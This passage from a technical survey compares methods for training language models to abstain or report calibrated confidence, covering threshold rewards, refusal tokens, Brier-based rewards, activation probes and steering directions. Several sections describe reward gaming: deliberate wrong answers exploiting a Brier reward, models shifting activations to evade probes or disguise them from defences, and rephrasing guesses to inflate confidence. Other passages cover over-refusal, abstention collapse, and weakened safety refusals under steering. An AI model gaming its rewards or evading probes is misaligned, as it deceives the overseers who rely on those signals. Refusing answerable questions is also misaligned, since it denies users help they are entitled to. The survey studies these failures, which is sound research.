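Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half from HotpotQA, with confidence thresholds up to 0.9 in steps of 0.01. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19 to 49 per cent and the accuracy of attempted answers from about 68 to 81 per cent. Accuracy at the 0.9 threshold was still about nine points below the target. In reruns, the earlier method and TruthRL hardly responded to the threshold.

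The test of thresholds outside the training range used problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, with 1,024 samples for each threshold. Between 0.90 and 0.95, abstentions and accuracy continued their earlier trends. This is a short extrapolation in a subject the model had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the model would behave at 0.99.

The method did badly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA on which the model got about 5 per cent right when it had to answer. He and colleagues found that accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 0.381 over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, against 0.389 for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. They also scored each response at $1-t$ if correct, $-t$ if wrong and 0 if declined. The average was −0.107, so refusing every question would have scored better. A 30-billion-parameter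 model did no better, at −0.132. The researchers suggest that the model mostly lacks the facts needed for this benchmark, which leaves few correct answers for a threshold to separate from wrong ones.

### Refusal tokens

A model's output probabilities can also be used to adjust how often it answers. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds two special tokens to the vocabulary. In the training data, every refusal begins with the refuse token and every other response with the respond token, so the model learns to predict one of the two before it writes anything else. At inference, the system picks the refuse token if its probability is above a cut-off $T$, and the model continues with a refusal. Raising $T$ makes the model answer more often, with no further training.

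For example, one question asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low $T$, the model's response explains that H. G. Wells wrote it. With a high $T$, it gives a year.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from a dataset called CoCoNot. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 similar-looking ones it should answer. Changing the threshold $T$ raised or lowered correct and mistaken refusals together. When the training data also included about 1,000 answerable requests that resembled ones to refuse, the model trained with refusal tokens offered better trade-offs than one trained without them. With a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse, they could also change the refusal rate for one kind of request without affecting the others.

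This adjustment needs no thresholds in the training data, so every value of $T$ is new to the model and the refusal rate can vary smoothly. But $T$ does not correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. Setting it to 0.3, for example, does not make 70 per cent of the answers right, so a developer has to test several values on questions with known answers and choose one.

CoCoNot's refusals also depend on the kind of request. They cover unsafe requests, incomplete questions and questions that nobody can answer, and the labels are the same for every model. Testing the method on missing knowledge would mean putting the refuse token before the "I don't know" targets from refusal-aware tuning. Cross-entropy training would then push the token's probability towards the share of similar questions labelled unknown. That share depends on the labelling cut-off, so the cut-off would still affect what the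 model learned.

### Reporting a confidence with every answer

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right, leaving the system to withhold answers below a cut-off. This works only if training gives the model a reason to report its confidence honestly. The Brier score of a stated confidence $c$ is

$$(c - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the model gets a question right 70 per cent of the time, its average score is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$:

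| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The honest report of 0.7 gives the lowest average score. In general, if the chance of being right is $q$ and the reported confidence is $c$, the average score is $q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$, which is lowest only when $c = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

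A reward based only on the Brier score has a loophole. On the same question, a model that deliberately answered wrongly and reported a confidence of 0 would score a perfect 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

An honest model now earns $q^2$ on average, or 0.49 here, while a deliberate wrong answer earns nothing. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

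*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the closing of this loophole to the Brier score's limited range, unlike the logarithmic score's. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so a deliberate error would score higher. But a deliberate error would also score higher under the Brier score alone, even though it is bounded. Adding a point for correctness makes honest attempts worthwhile.

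Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from thresholds. They rescaled their original reward to 1 for a correct answer, $2t-1$ for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves Chow's threshold at $t$. Suppose the model reports a confidence $c$ and the system shows the answer only when $t$ is at most $c$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2,$$

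and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. These are the two values of $R$ above. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every cut-off at once, without any threshold in the prompt. *TIAR* describes the work as scaling the abstention reward to $2t-1$ for a risk level that the user supplies, but Wu and colleagues used that form as a step towards the reward for reported confidence.

They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The table's third column gives the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

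| Model | Accuracy | Correct ranked above wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, no further training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Trained with a right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Trained with the confidence reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model was far less accurate than GPT-5 but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With only 100 problems, a difference of three or four points in accuracy means little, but the gain in calibration is large.

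*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a summary from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy. The tests included six datasets that the model had not trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the same model's calibration. Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to score the answers.

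Since the cut-off plays no part in training, a developer can choose any value, but it can only be as precise as the confidence the model reports. He et al. trained their own RLCR model and found that it reported confidence only in tenths, so cut-offs of 0.71 and 0.79 would withhold the same answers. Their threshold-trained model responded to changes of 0.01 in the threshold. The two methods' scores were otherwise close. Pooled over all the test questions and scored by the same rule as on SimpleQA, RLCR did better at 4 billion parameters, scoring 0.235 to 0.214, and the threshold method did better at 30 billion, scoring 0.261 to 0.236.

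### Che and colleagues' repair

Che and colleagues recommend reporting confidence for a different reason, which is to avoid abstention collapse. Their reward is also a point system for correctness minus a Brier score, but they give correctness a weight α:

$$r = \alpha\,y + 1 - (c-y)^2.$$

They prove that a gain in accuracy increases the reward at every level of ability only if α is above 1. At α = 1, the weight RLCR uses, an honest model's reward grows with $q^2$, which gives it almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Going from 2 to 4 per cent accuracy on such a question adds about 0.001 to the average reward at α = 1, compared with about 0.02 at α = 2, the value they used.

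In one simulation with an error penalty of 4.5, the model trained to abstain stopped answering altogether. A model trained to report its confidence, with a cut-off applied afterwards, answered 44 per cent of the questions, close to the best policy's 47 per cent.

They then tested the repair on the Qwen2.5 models whose refusals had collapsed, with the same mix of easy and hard factual questions. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98 per cent coverage, 94 per cent accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

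The coverage results show that the model did not collapse, but the calibration results are weaker than they look. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time and reports 0.69 for every question gets a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. At 94 per cent accuracy, the same kind of constant report gets about 0.06. If the accuracy figures and the Brier scores cover the same questions, the trained reports were hardly better than always reporting the average accuracy, and most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. When a model reports the same confidence for every question, a cut-off cannot separate the questions it should answer from those it should decline.

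Che and colleagues say that the smaller model's results establish only the direction of the change, and they attribute its limited coverage to the way they read its confidence. They used a linear probe on the model's internal state, after it had read the question and before it wrote an answer, rather than asking the model for a number. They did not test whether the repair works when the model states its confidence in words. They also did not vary the cut-off on the language models, although the method would allow it.

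### Thresholds given to untrained models

Some models may be able to follow a stated confidence threshold without any special training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four answer options. They first measured each model's confidence in its chosen option when it could not abstain. They took one measure from the output probabilities and another from the model's own rating in a separate prompt.

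They then offered a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the models to be careful. The models' confidence in the first stage predicted which questions they declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other explanations, such as the topic or form of the question. In the last stage, they gave the models a confidence threshold and varied it. They prompted the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and output the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. They conclude that the models used their confidence to follow the instructed policy.

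This is evidence that the models act on an instructed threshold. Their own confidence ratings influenced when they abstained, even though the output probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a model whose ratings are too high can follow a threshold of 0.8 exactly and still be right far less than 80 per cent of the time.

The wording of the prompt appears to matter a great deal. GPT-4o declined no medical exam questions under Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts, which stated only the penalty for an error. Kumaran and colleagues' prompts explained how to apply the threshold. The two experiments also used different questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the wording. Che and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 91 per cent of the questions it knew when the prompt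 did not mention abstaining, and 51 per cent when it did.

Models also differ in how they respond to the same instructions. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions, despite being told it is "better to be safe than sorry". Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward does not teach a model to use a confidence threshold either. When He and colleagues put a threshold in the prompts of models trained this way, the abstention rate hardly changed as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

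## Training abstention to follow internal signs of correctness

A stated threshold helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and without further training, models make only weak use of this ability. In one experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 2,000 SimpleQA questions and then got the option to abstain. It abstained on 75 per cent of the questions it had answered incorrectly and 62 per cent of those it had answered correctly. Measurements inside a network can separate right answers from wrong ones better than this, and several groups now use them to train models to abstain.

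### Four kinds of signal

Researchers read a model's confidence in an answer in four main ways:

- They average the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For an answer $t_1, \dots, t_m$ to a question $q$, this is $s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. It costs nothing extra, because the model computes these numbers anyway.
- They show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" instead of the word that comes out.
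- They sample several answers and measure how well these agree, as R-Tuning-U does for its labels.
- They train a probe on the network's activations, using questions with reference answers.

Researchers often score such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a right answer above a wrong one (0.5 for a random signal). In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that answer probability had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86 in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

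A model's scores for "yes" and "no" can be informative even when its answers are useless. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every item in a test of validity, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. The gap between its "yes" and "no" scores still ranked the valid items above the invalid ones at 0.887. No probe was needed to find this, because the information was already in the output scores and only the cut-off was wrong.

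Probes can produce larger gaps. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the subtraction means little, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above benign ones, while 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards caught at one operating point. The probe also learned from labelled cases, so its success shows that a classifier can identify hazards from the activations, but not that the model has identified them.

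Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between a model's output probabilities and its own confidence ratings, so these two signals of correctness overlap only partly.

### The model's doubt as a training label

Asaria and colleagues used answer probability instead of reference answers. They scored each training question once with the untrained model, gave the lowest-scoring questions the target "I'm not sure", and kept the model's own answer as the target for the rest. They compared the result with R-Tuning-style relabelling, which needs reference answers, at about the same coverage.

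None of the six models showed a detectable difference between tuning with the free labels and tuning with the correctness labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, 16 per cent of the answers were wrong with the free labels and 15 per cent with the correctness labels, against 45 per cent before tuning. The lack of a detectable difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of labels are equally good. Qwen3-4B answered only 9 per cent of the 700 test questions, or about 63, and a sample that small could hide a sizeable difference. It also gave only about 7 right answers per hundred questions, down from 34 before tuning.

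A control experiment gave the low-confidence questions more weight in the loss instead of changing their targets to "I'm not sure". This did not reduce errors, so extra training on hard questions does not explain the gain.

The method cannot detect confident errors, and it trains the model to repeat them because the model's own wrong answer stays as the target. Asaria and colleagues report confident errors on 36 per cent of all questions. They must have used a looser cut-off for that figure than for the matched comparison, in which no model answered more than 38 per cent of the questions and most of those answers were right.

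### Removing the questions near the boundary

A probe can draw on much more of the network than one probability. GeoDe, the method that An and colleagues propose, uses a probe to choose both the training questions and their labels:

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA training questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the last layer's activations at the final token of each question, before the model writes anything. Call this vector $\mathbf{x}$, and fit a probe $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$ that predicts whether the answer was right.
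3. For each of the remaining training questions, compute the signed distance from the probe's boundary, $d(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. A positive value means that the probe expects a right answer.
4. Discard the three quarters of the questions closest to the boundary.
5. Keep the reference answer as the target on the positive side, and change the target to "I don't know" on the negative side.
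6. Fine-tune the model on what is left.

In step 5, the probe's result takes priority over the evidence from the model's answer. A lucky guess far on the negative side becomes "I don't know". A question far on the positive side keeps its answer, even if the model got it wrong through a slip.

An and colleagues call the region near the boundary the gray zone. They sorted the questions into ten groups by distance from it. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 in the nearest group and rose steadily with distance.

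They report F1 scores for answering and abstaining, which hide how many errors of each kind remain. The counts can be roughly reconstructed from these scores and the share of TriviaQA questions that each model knew before tuning, if we assume that the tuned models never get a known question wrong:

| Model | Training | Known questions declined, per hundred | Unknown questions answered wrongly, per hundred |
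|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | R-Tuning | 23 | 3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | GeoDe | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Tuning | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GeoDe | 16 | 7 |

By this estimate, the filter reduced over-abstention in one model and wrong answers in the other, each by a few questions per hundred.

An and colleagues tested GeoDe on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. When GeoDe read the activations after the model had answered, it gave 56 right and 9 wrong answers per hundred. Relabelling with the same kind of probe but without GeoDe's filter, which discards some questions, gave 55 right and 12 wrong, so the filter helped slightly on both counts. When the activations were read before the answer, GeoDe gave 52 right and 9 wrong, against 67 and 13 without the filter. In that version the filter lost about 16 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only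 if the error penalty λ is above about 4.

Two ablations make the explanation less certain. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B reached a combined F1 of 77.6 when trained on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and 73.2 when trained on the nearest quarter. Almost random labels should have lowered the score far more. The drop may have been this small because the probe's labels follow a single direction in the activations even when they predict correctness badly, so the model can learn them consistently.

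An and colleagues also trained on only the questions that the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. This scored 76.2, compared with 77.6 for GeoDe and 75.6 for the version that uses the activations after the answer. Agreement between samples therefore worked about as well as the probe, but it required ten times as much generation.

The probe is also easy to mislead with extra text. For the question "Who was Anakin Skywalker?", it estimated a 98 per cent chance that the model would answer correctly, and 95 per cent after a passage that names Darth Vader. After a further passage about the actor Jake Lloyd, the estimate fell to 59 per cent. That was still above the cut-off, and the model answered "Jake Lloyd".

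### Signals as targets and rewards

A model can also learn to report the signal itself. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses only supervised fine-tuning to train reasoning models to state the confidence that a calibrated probe computes from their activations. The deployed system then needs no probe, because the model states its confidence in its output.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as graders in reinforcement learning. One set of probes finds factual claims in Gemma-3-12B's long answers and flags those that look invented. The model is then asked to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another set of probes scores the retraction or correction. All the probes were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Scoring an attempt with probes costs about a ninetieth as much as scoring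 it with Gemini.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Corrections made while the system ran, with probes still flagging claims, accounted for 48 percentage points of that reduction. Only 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself.

### CalibraRL

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward for answering and the reward for abstaining to different signals. Every question comes with five retrieved Wikipedia passages, so "I don't know" can mean that the passages did not help or that the model lacks the fact.

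For an answer, the signal is $c$, the average probability of its tokens. With $y$ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2.$$

A correct answer scores 0.995 at $c$ = 0.9 and 0.755 at $c$ = 0.3, while a wrong answer scores −1.41 at $c$ = 0.9 and −1.05 at $c$ = 0.3.

For an abstention, the signal is how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeeded. Zhang and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the model's accuracy on the question, update it with the right and wrong answers among those attempts, and calculate the probability $P$ that the accuracy is below one half. An abstention earns $0.5\,(2P-1)$. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, $P$ is 0.94 and each abstention earns 0.44. With five right answers and one wrong one, an abstention earns −0.44. With one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the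 evidence is weaker and each abstention earns 0.25.

GRPO's normalisation removes some of the new rewards' effect. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is ±√7, the same as under the ternary reward. The new rewards can change an update only in groups with more varied outcomes.

The table gives averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, calculated from the published scores and written as right / wrong / declined per hundred questions.

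| Training | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 54 / 46 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 31 / 16 / 53 | 36 / 23 / 41 |
| TruthRL | 42 / 20 / 38 | 38 / 23 / 39 |
| CalibraRL | 36 / 14 / 50 | 40 / 19 / 41 |

For Qwen, CalibraRL gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. For Llama, it gives 6 fewer of each, so the two methods tie at λ = 1. Without its two new rewards, CalibraRL reduces to the ternary reward. For Qwen, either new reward alone produced most of the gain, and adding the other raised right answers minus wrong ones by less than one point.

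CalibraRL also cut the calibration error of the token probabilities by 31 per cent on average.

### Why a model that has the signal still answers

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that control whether it answers or declines. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on unanswerable inputs, such as questions with no definite answer or with a necessary document removed. Their results do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main problem in factual recall.

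They measured the model's decision to answer or abstain just before its first word, as the score of the most likely token that begins an answer minus the score of the most likely token that begins an abstention. The sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable inputs with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

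Each attention head and feed-forward block adds its own contribution to this margin. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to widen the gap in the margin between answerable and unanswerable inputs, then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. They labelled components as promoting commitment if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open. About 5 per cent of the components in the median model fell into one of these two groups.

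The commitment components tend to be in earlier layers and the abstention components in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model builds up a tendency to answer that the abstention components are often too weak to reverse.

They tested this by amplifying each group, at up to three times its normal strength:

| Intervention | Answerable inputs declined | Unanswerable inputs answered |
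|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both interventions reduce one kind of error but increase the other by nearly the same amount, as moving a threshold does. Amplifying the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but the model still answered many unanswerable inputs even with the abstention components amplified a thousandfold.

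The labels can be misleading. The gates reflect how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable inputs, so a component that mainly detects missing information can also receive the "commitment" label. Removing the commitment components flipped 31.7 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent the other way, the opposite of what the name suggests. It also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17. These components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer.

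That information is easier to use before the network adds up the contributions of the circuit's components. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions raised decision accuracy from 69 to 81 per cent and cut unnecessary refusals from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The same classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached about 69 per cent, no better than the margin. But the classifier is not part of the model, and Nguyen and colleagues did not train the model to act on its output.

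### Abstention directions

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed the activations directly. They built pairs of questions that differ only in what should make the model abstain. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. Other pairs differ in whether the question is ambiguous or the request is harmful.

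For each cause, they averaged the activations at the last token over 64 questions of each kind, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get an abstention direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. They then added $m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer of Qwen3-4B while the model answered new questions.

With $m$ = 16 in some middle layers, the model declined more of the questions about invented things and more of the ambiguous ones, but also more questions that it should have answered. With $m$ = −16, it declined fewer of the questions that called for abstention. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. Directions computed from unmatched questions in separate datasets had smaller effects than those computed from matched pairs. Kumaran and colleagues likewise changed how often models abstained by intervening on the models' internal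 representations of confidence.

The directions for different causes of abstention overlap. The cosine similarity between the missing-knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, which is small but well outside the range of about ±0.02 for random directions. In one test, the researchers subtracted the safety direction and asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model abstained, while the altered one named an actress who does not exist. Itai and colleagues warn that reducing over-abstention could also weaken safety refusals.

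The pairs use invented names, so the direction may encode whether a name is unfamiliar rather than whether the model can answer the question. A model can recognise a minor footballer's name and still be unable to answer where he was born. Itai and colleagues cite interpretability work by Lindsey and colleagues that fits this reading. In that account, a model declines to answer by default unless features for a familiar entity suppress the refusal. Hallucinations occur when these features suppress it for an entity about which the model has too little information. Itai and colleagues also did not check whether the answers that the altered model still gave were correct.

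### When training shifts the signal

A signal that predicts errors before training may stop doing so once the reward depends on it. If a probe uses one direction in the activations to predict that an answer is probably wrong, and the training loss penalises the model for that prediction, the model could learn to decline questions it would get wrong. It could also shift its activations away from that direction and keep giving the same wrong answers, which may require a smaller change to its parameters.

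How vulnerable a method is to gaming depends on where the signal enters training. GeoDe and the method of Asaria and colleagues compute their signals once, before training, so later updates cannot influence the labels. Prasad and colleagues run their reward probes on the activations of the frozen original model, so the trained model could game the score only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations.

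CalibraRL is more exposed because it uses token probabilities from the model being trained, although it passes no gradient through them. Averaging over tokens also makes confidence depend on wording. If the model gives a name a probability of 0.3, its confidence is 0.3 when the name stands alone but about 0.91 in a ten-token sentence whose other words are nearly certain. The model could therefore earn more reward by rephrasing its guesses. This may explain part of the fall in calibration error, although the method asks for short answers, which leave less room for rephrasing.

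Experiments elsewhere, cited in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), have had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave trained models on preferences informed by a lie detector and got honesty under some set-ups and evasion under others. Bailey and colleagues showed that models can learn to disguise their activations from defences that read them. But Papadatos and Freedman penalised a probe's predictions in training and reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

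The most useful distinction is whether a gradient passes through the probe during training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 result in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterwards, even when its score was used in training, provided that no gradient passed through it. With a gradient, the optimiser can compute how to move the activations to change the score. Without one, training can only favour responses that happened to score well, so any shift in the activations is a side effect.

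Internal signs of correctness often remain readable after training that does not use them. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a frozen probe could still read the internal state of models that gave the same verdict every time as a result of reinforcement learning. They also cite evidence that supervised fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to say "I don't know" while a probe fitted on the original model still separates answerable from unanswerable questions. However, training for accuracy can weaken confidence signals.

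Most of these experiments concern deception, toxicity or unanswerable questions, so they give indirect evidence about how models handle facts they do not know. A direct test would be to fit a probe before training with CalibraRL's reward, apply it unchanged afterwards, and compare how well the probe and the token probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. If only the token probabilities had improved, the training would have changed that signal more than the model's judgement of its answers.

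## Trained abstention compared with prompts and external filters

Training a model to abstain takes labelled questions, computing time and care to avoid collapse. A prompt that allows "I don't know" and a filter that withholds low-confidence answers both require far fewer resources.

### Telling the model when to abstain

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. When the researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message, describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models declined more of the unanswerable questions, with no significant rise in unjustified abstentions.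 They consider such a prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

A prompt can describe problems that are visible in a question's text, such as a missing weight or a false premise, but it can't list every fact a particular model has failed to retain, such as the birthplaces of certain footballers. The model has to judge its own knowledge in those cases, and models respond very differently when asked to do so. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 mini 29 per cent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2 per cent, which shows that abstention collapse can occur without abstention training. Older results also favour training over a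 plain prompt, since Cheng and colleagues' DPO model did better than a prompted model on both correct answers and correct refusals.

### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

I-CALM is a longer prompt that instructs the model to give its confidence with each answer. It states that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, and it lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. To find out how many correct answers the model lost by abstaining, Zong and colleagues then required a best guess on every question it had declined. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per hundred questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

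| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that doesn't mention abstaining | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Plain "I don't know" prompt | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Filter on the model's stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

Compared with the plain prompt, I-CALM gains about 14 right answers and adds about 14 wrong ones, so the two tie at λ = 1. By Chow's rule, the announced payoffs call for an answer only above a confidence of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.7, but only about 64 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. Under those payoffs, I-CALM earns about 34 points per hundred questions, the plain prompt 45, and a model that declined everything 40. The payoffs change how often the model abstains, but it does not apply them as a rule. (Zong and colleagues do not claim that it does.)

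I-CALM performed worst on GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues measure how well a method targets its abstentions by subtracting the share of right answers it withholds from the share of wrong answers it withholds. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM scored 28.7 per cent higher on this measure than the best filter at the same coverage. Of the prompt's three parts, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect, and asking the models for their confidence kept them from declining indiscriminately. Mohamadi and colleagues may have seen so little response because their prompts stated only a penalty for errors.

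### What an "Unknown" option does

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it decline questions it would have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it 34.5 per cent of the time and lowered their accuracy by 19.8 points. Adding it to 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

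Replacing the abstention word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had little effect, changing the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One response contained the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues then removed the third option and asked again about the problems the models had declined. The models got 66 per cent of them right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the models knew the answers to about 32 per cent of these problems (2 × 0.66 − 1). They seem to have been truly uncertain about the rest, and declining a problem with a 66 per cent chance of success is reasonable if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. The models also chose "Unknown" for 85 per cent of the problems whose correct label was "Unknown", so they were not choosing it at random.

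The result may instead reflect what "Unknown" means in these two logic datasets, where it is a verdict that the premises do not settle the conclusion. A model that chooses it may be misjudging the premises rather than admitting ignorance. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models attributed at least 94.6 per cent of them to the problem being unanswerable. Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of introspection, but we would also expect it if the models meant "Unknown" as a verdict. This would explain why the option has so little effect on multiple-choice questions, where it does not have that meaning.

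The researchers trace the tendency to choose "Unknown" to instruction tuning, the supervised stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the two smallest models chose "Unknown" more often after instruction tuning than before it. On the harder logic dataset, their mistaken abstentions rose by roughly one point for each point of accuracy they gained. In the two largest models, the difference nearly vanished. The researchers also measured how much adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" in the last eight layers of three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The rise was 13.9 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in a version that had only reinforcement learning.

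Ling and colleagues infer from the behavior of finished models that the training data probably contain refusals of both unanswerable questions and hard but answerable ones, and that the model can't tell the two apart. They also claim that the model's reasoning reaches the right answer and the last layers override it, but the evidence for this is weaker. A classifier that read the written reasoning on declined problems found the right conclusion in only 52 per cent of the cases where the reasoning reached one, which is no better than chance.

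### Splitting risk into answering and withholding

A filter avoids this problem because the model's prompt doesn't mention abstaining. A fair comparison between a filter and a trained model requires both to answer the same share of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore measures the share the trained model answers, ranks the filter's answers by confidence, and releases only that share, starting with the most confident.

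At equal coverage, a method can have a lower risk for two reasons. Its answers may be better, or it may be better at choosing which ones to withhold. Suppose the starting model answers $N$ questions and gets a share $r_0$ wrong. A method then answers a share $c$ of them and declines the rest. The number of wrong answers left is the original number, minus the errors the method corrected, plus the right answers it spoiled, minus the wrong answers it withheld. Dividing by the $cN$ questions still answered gives the risk:

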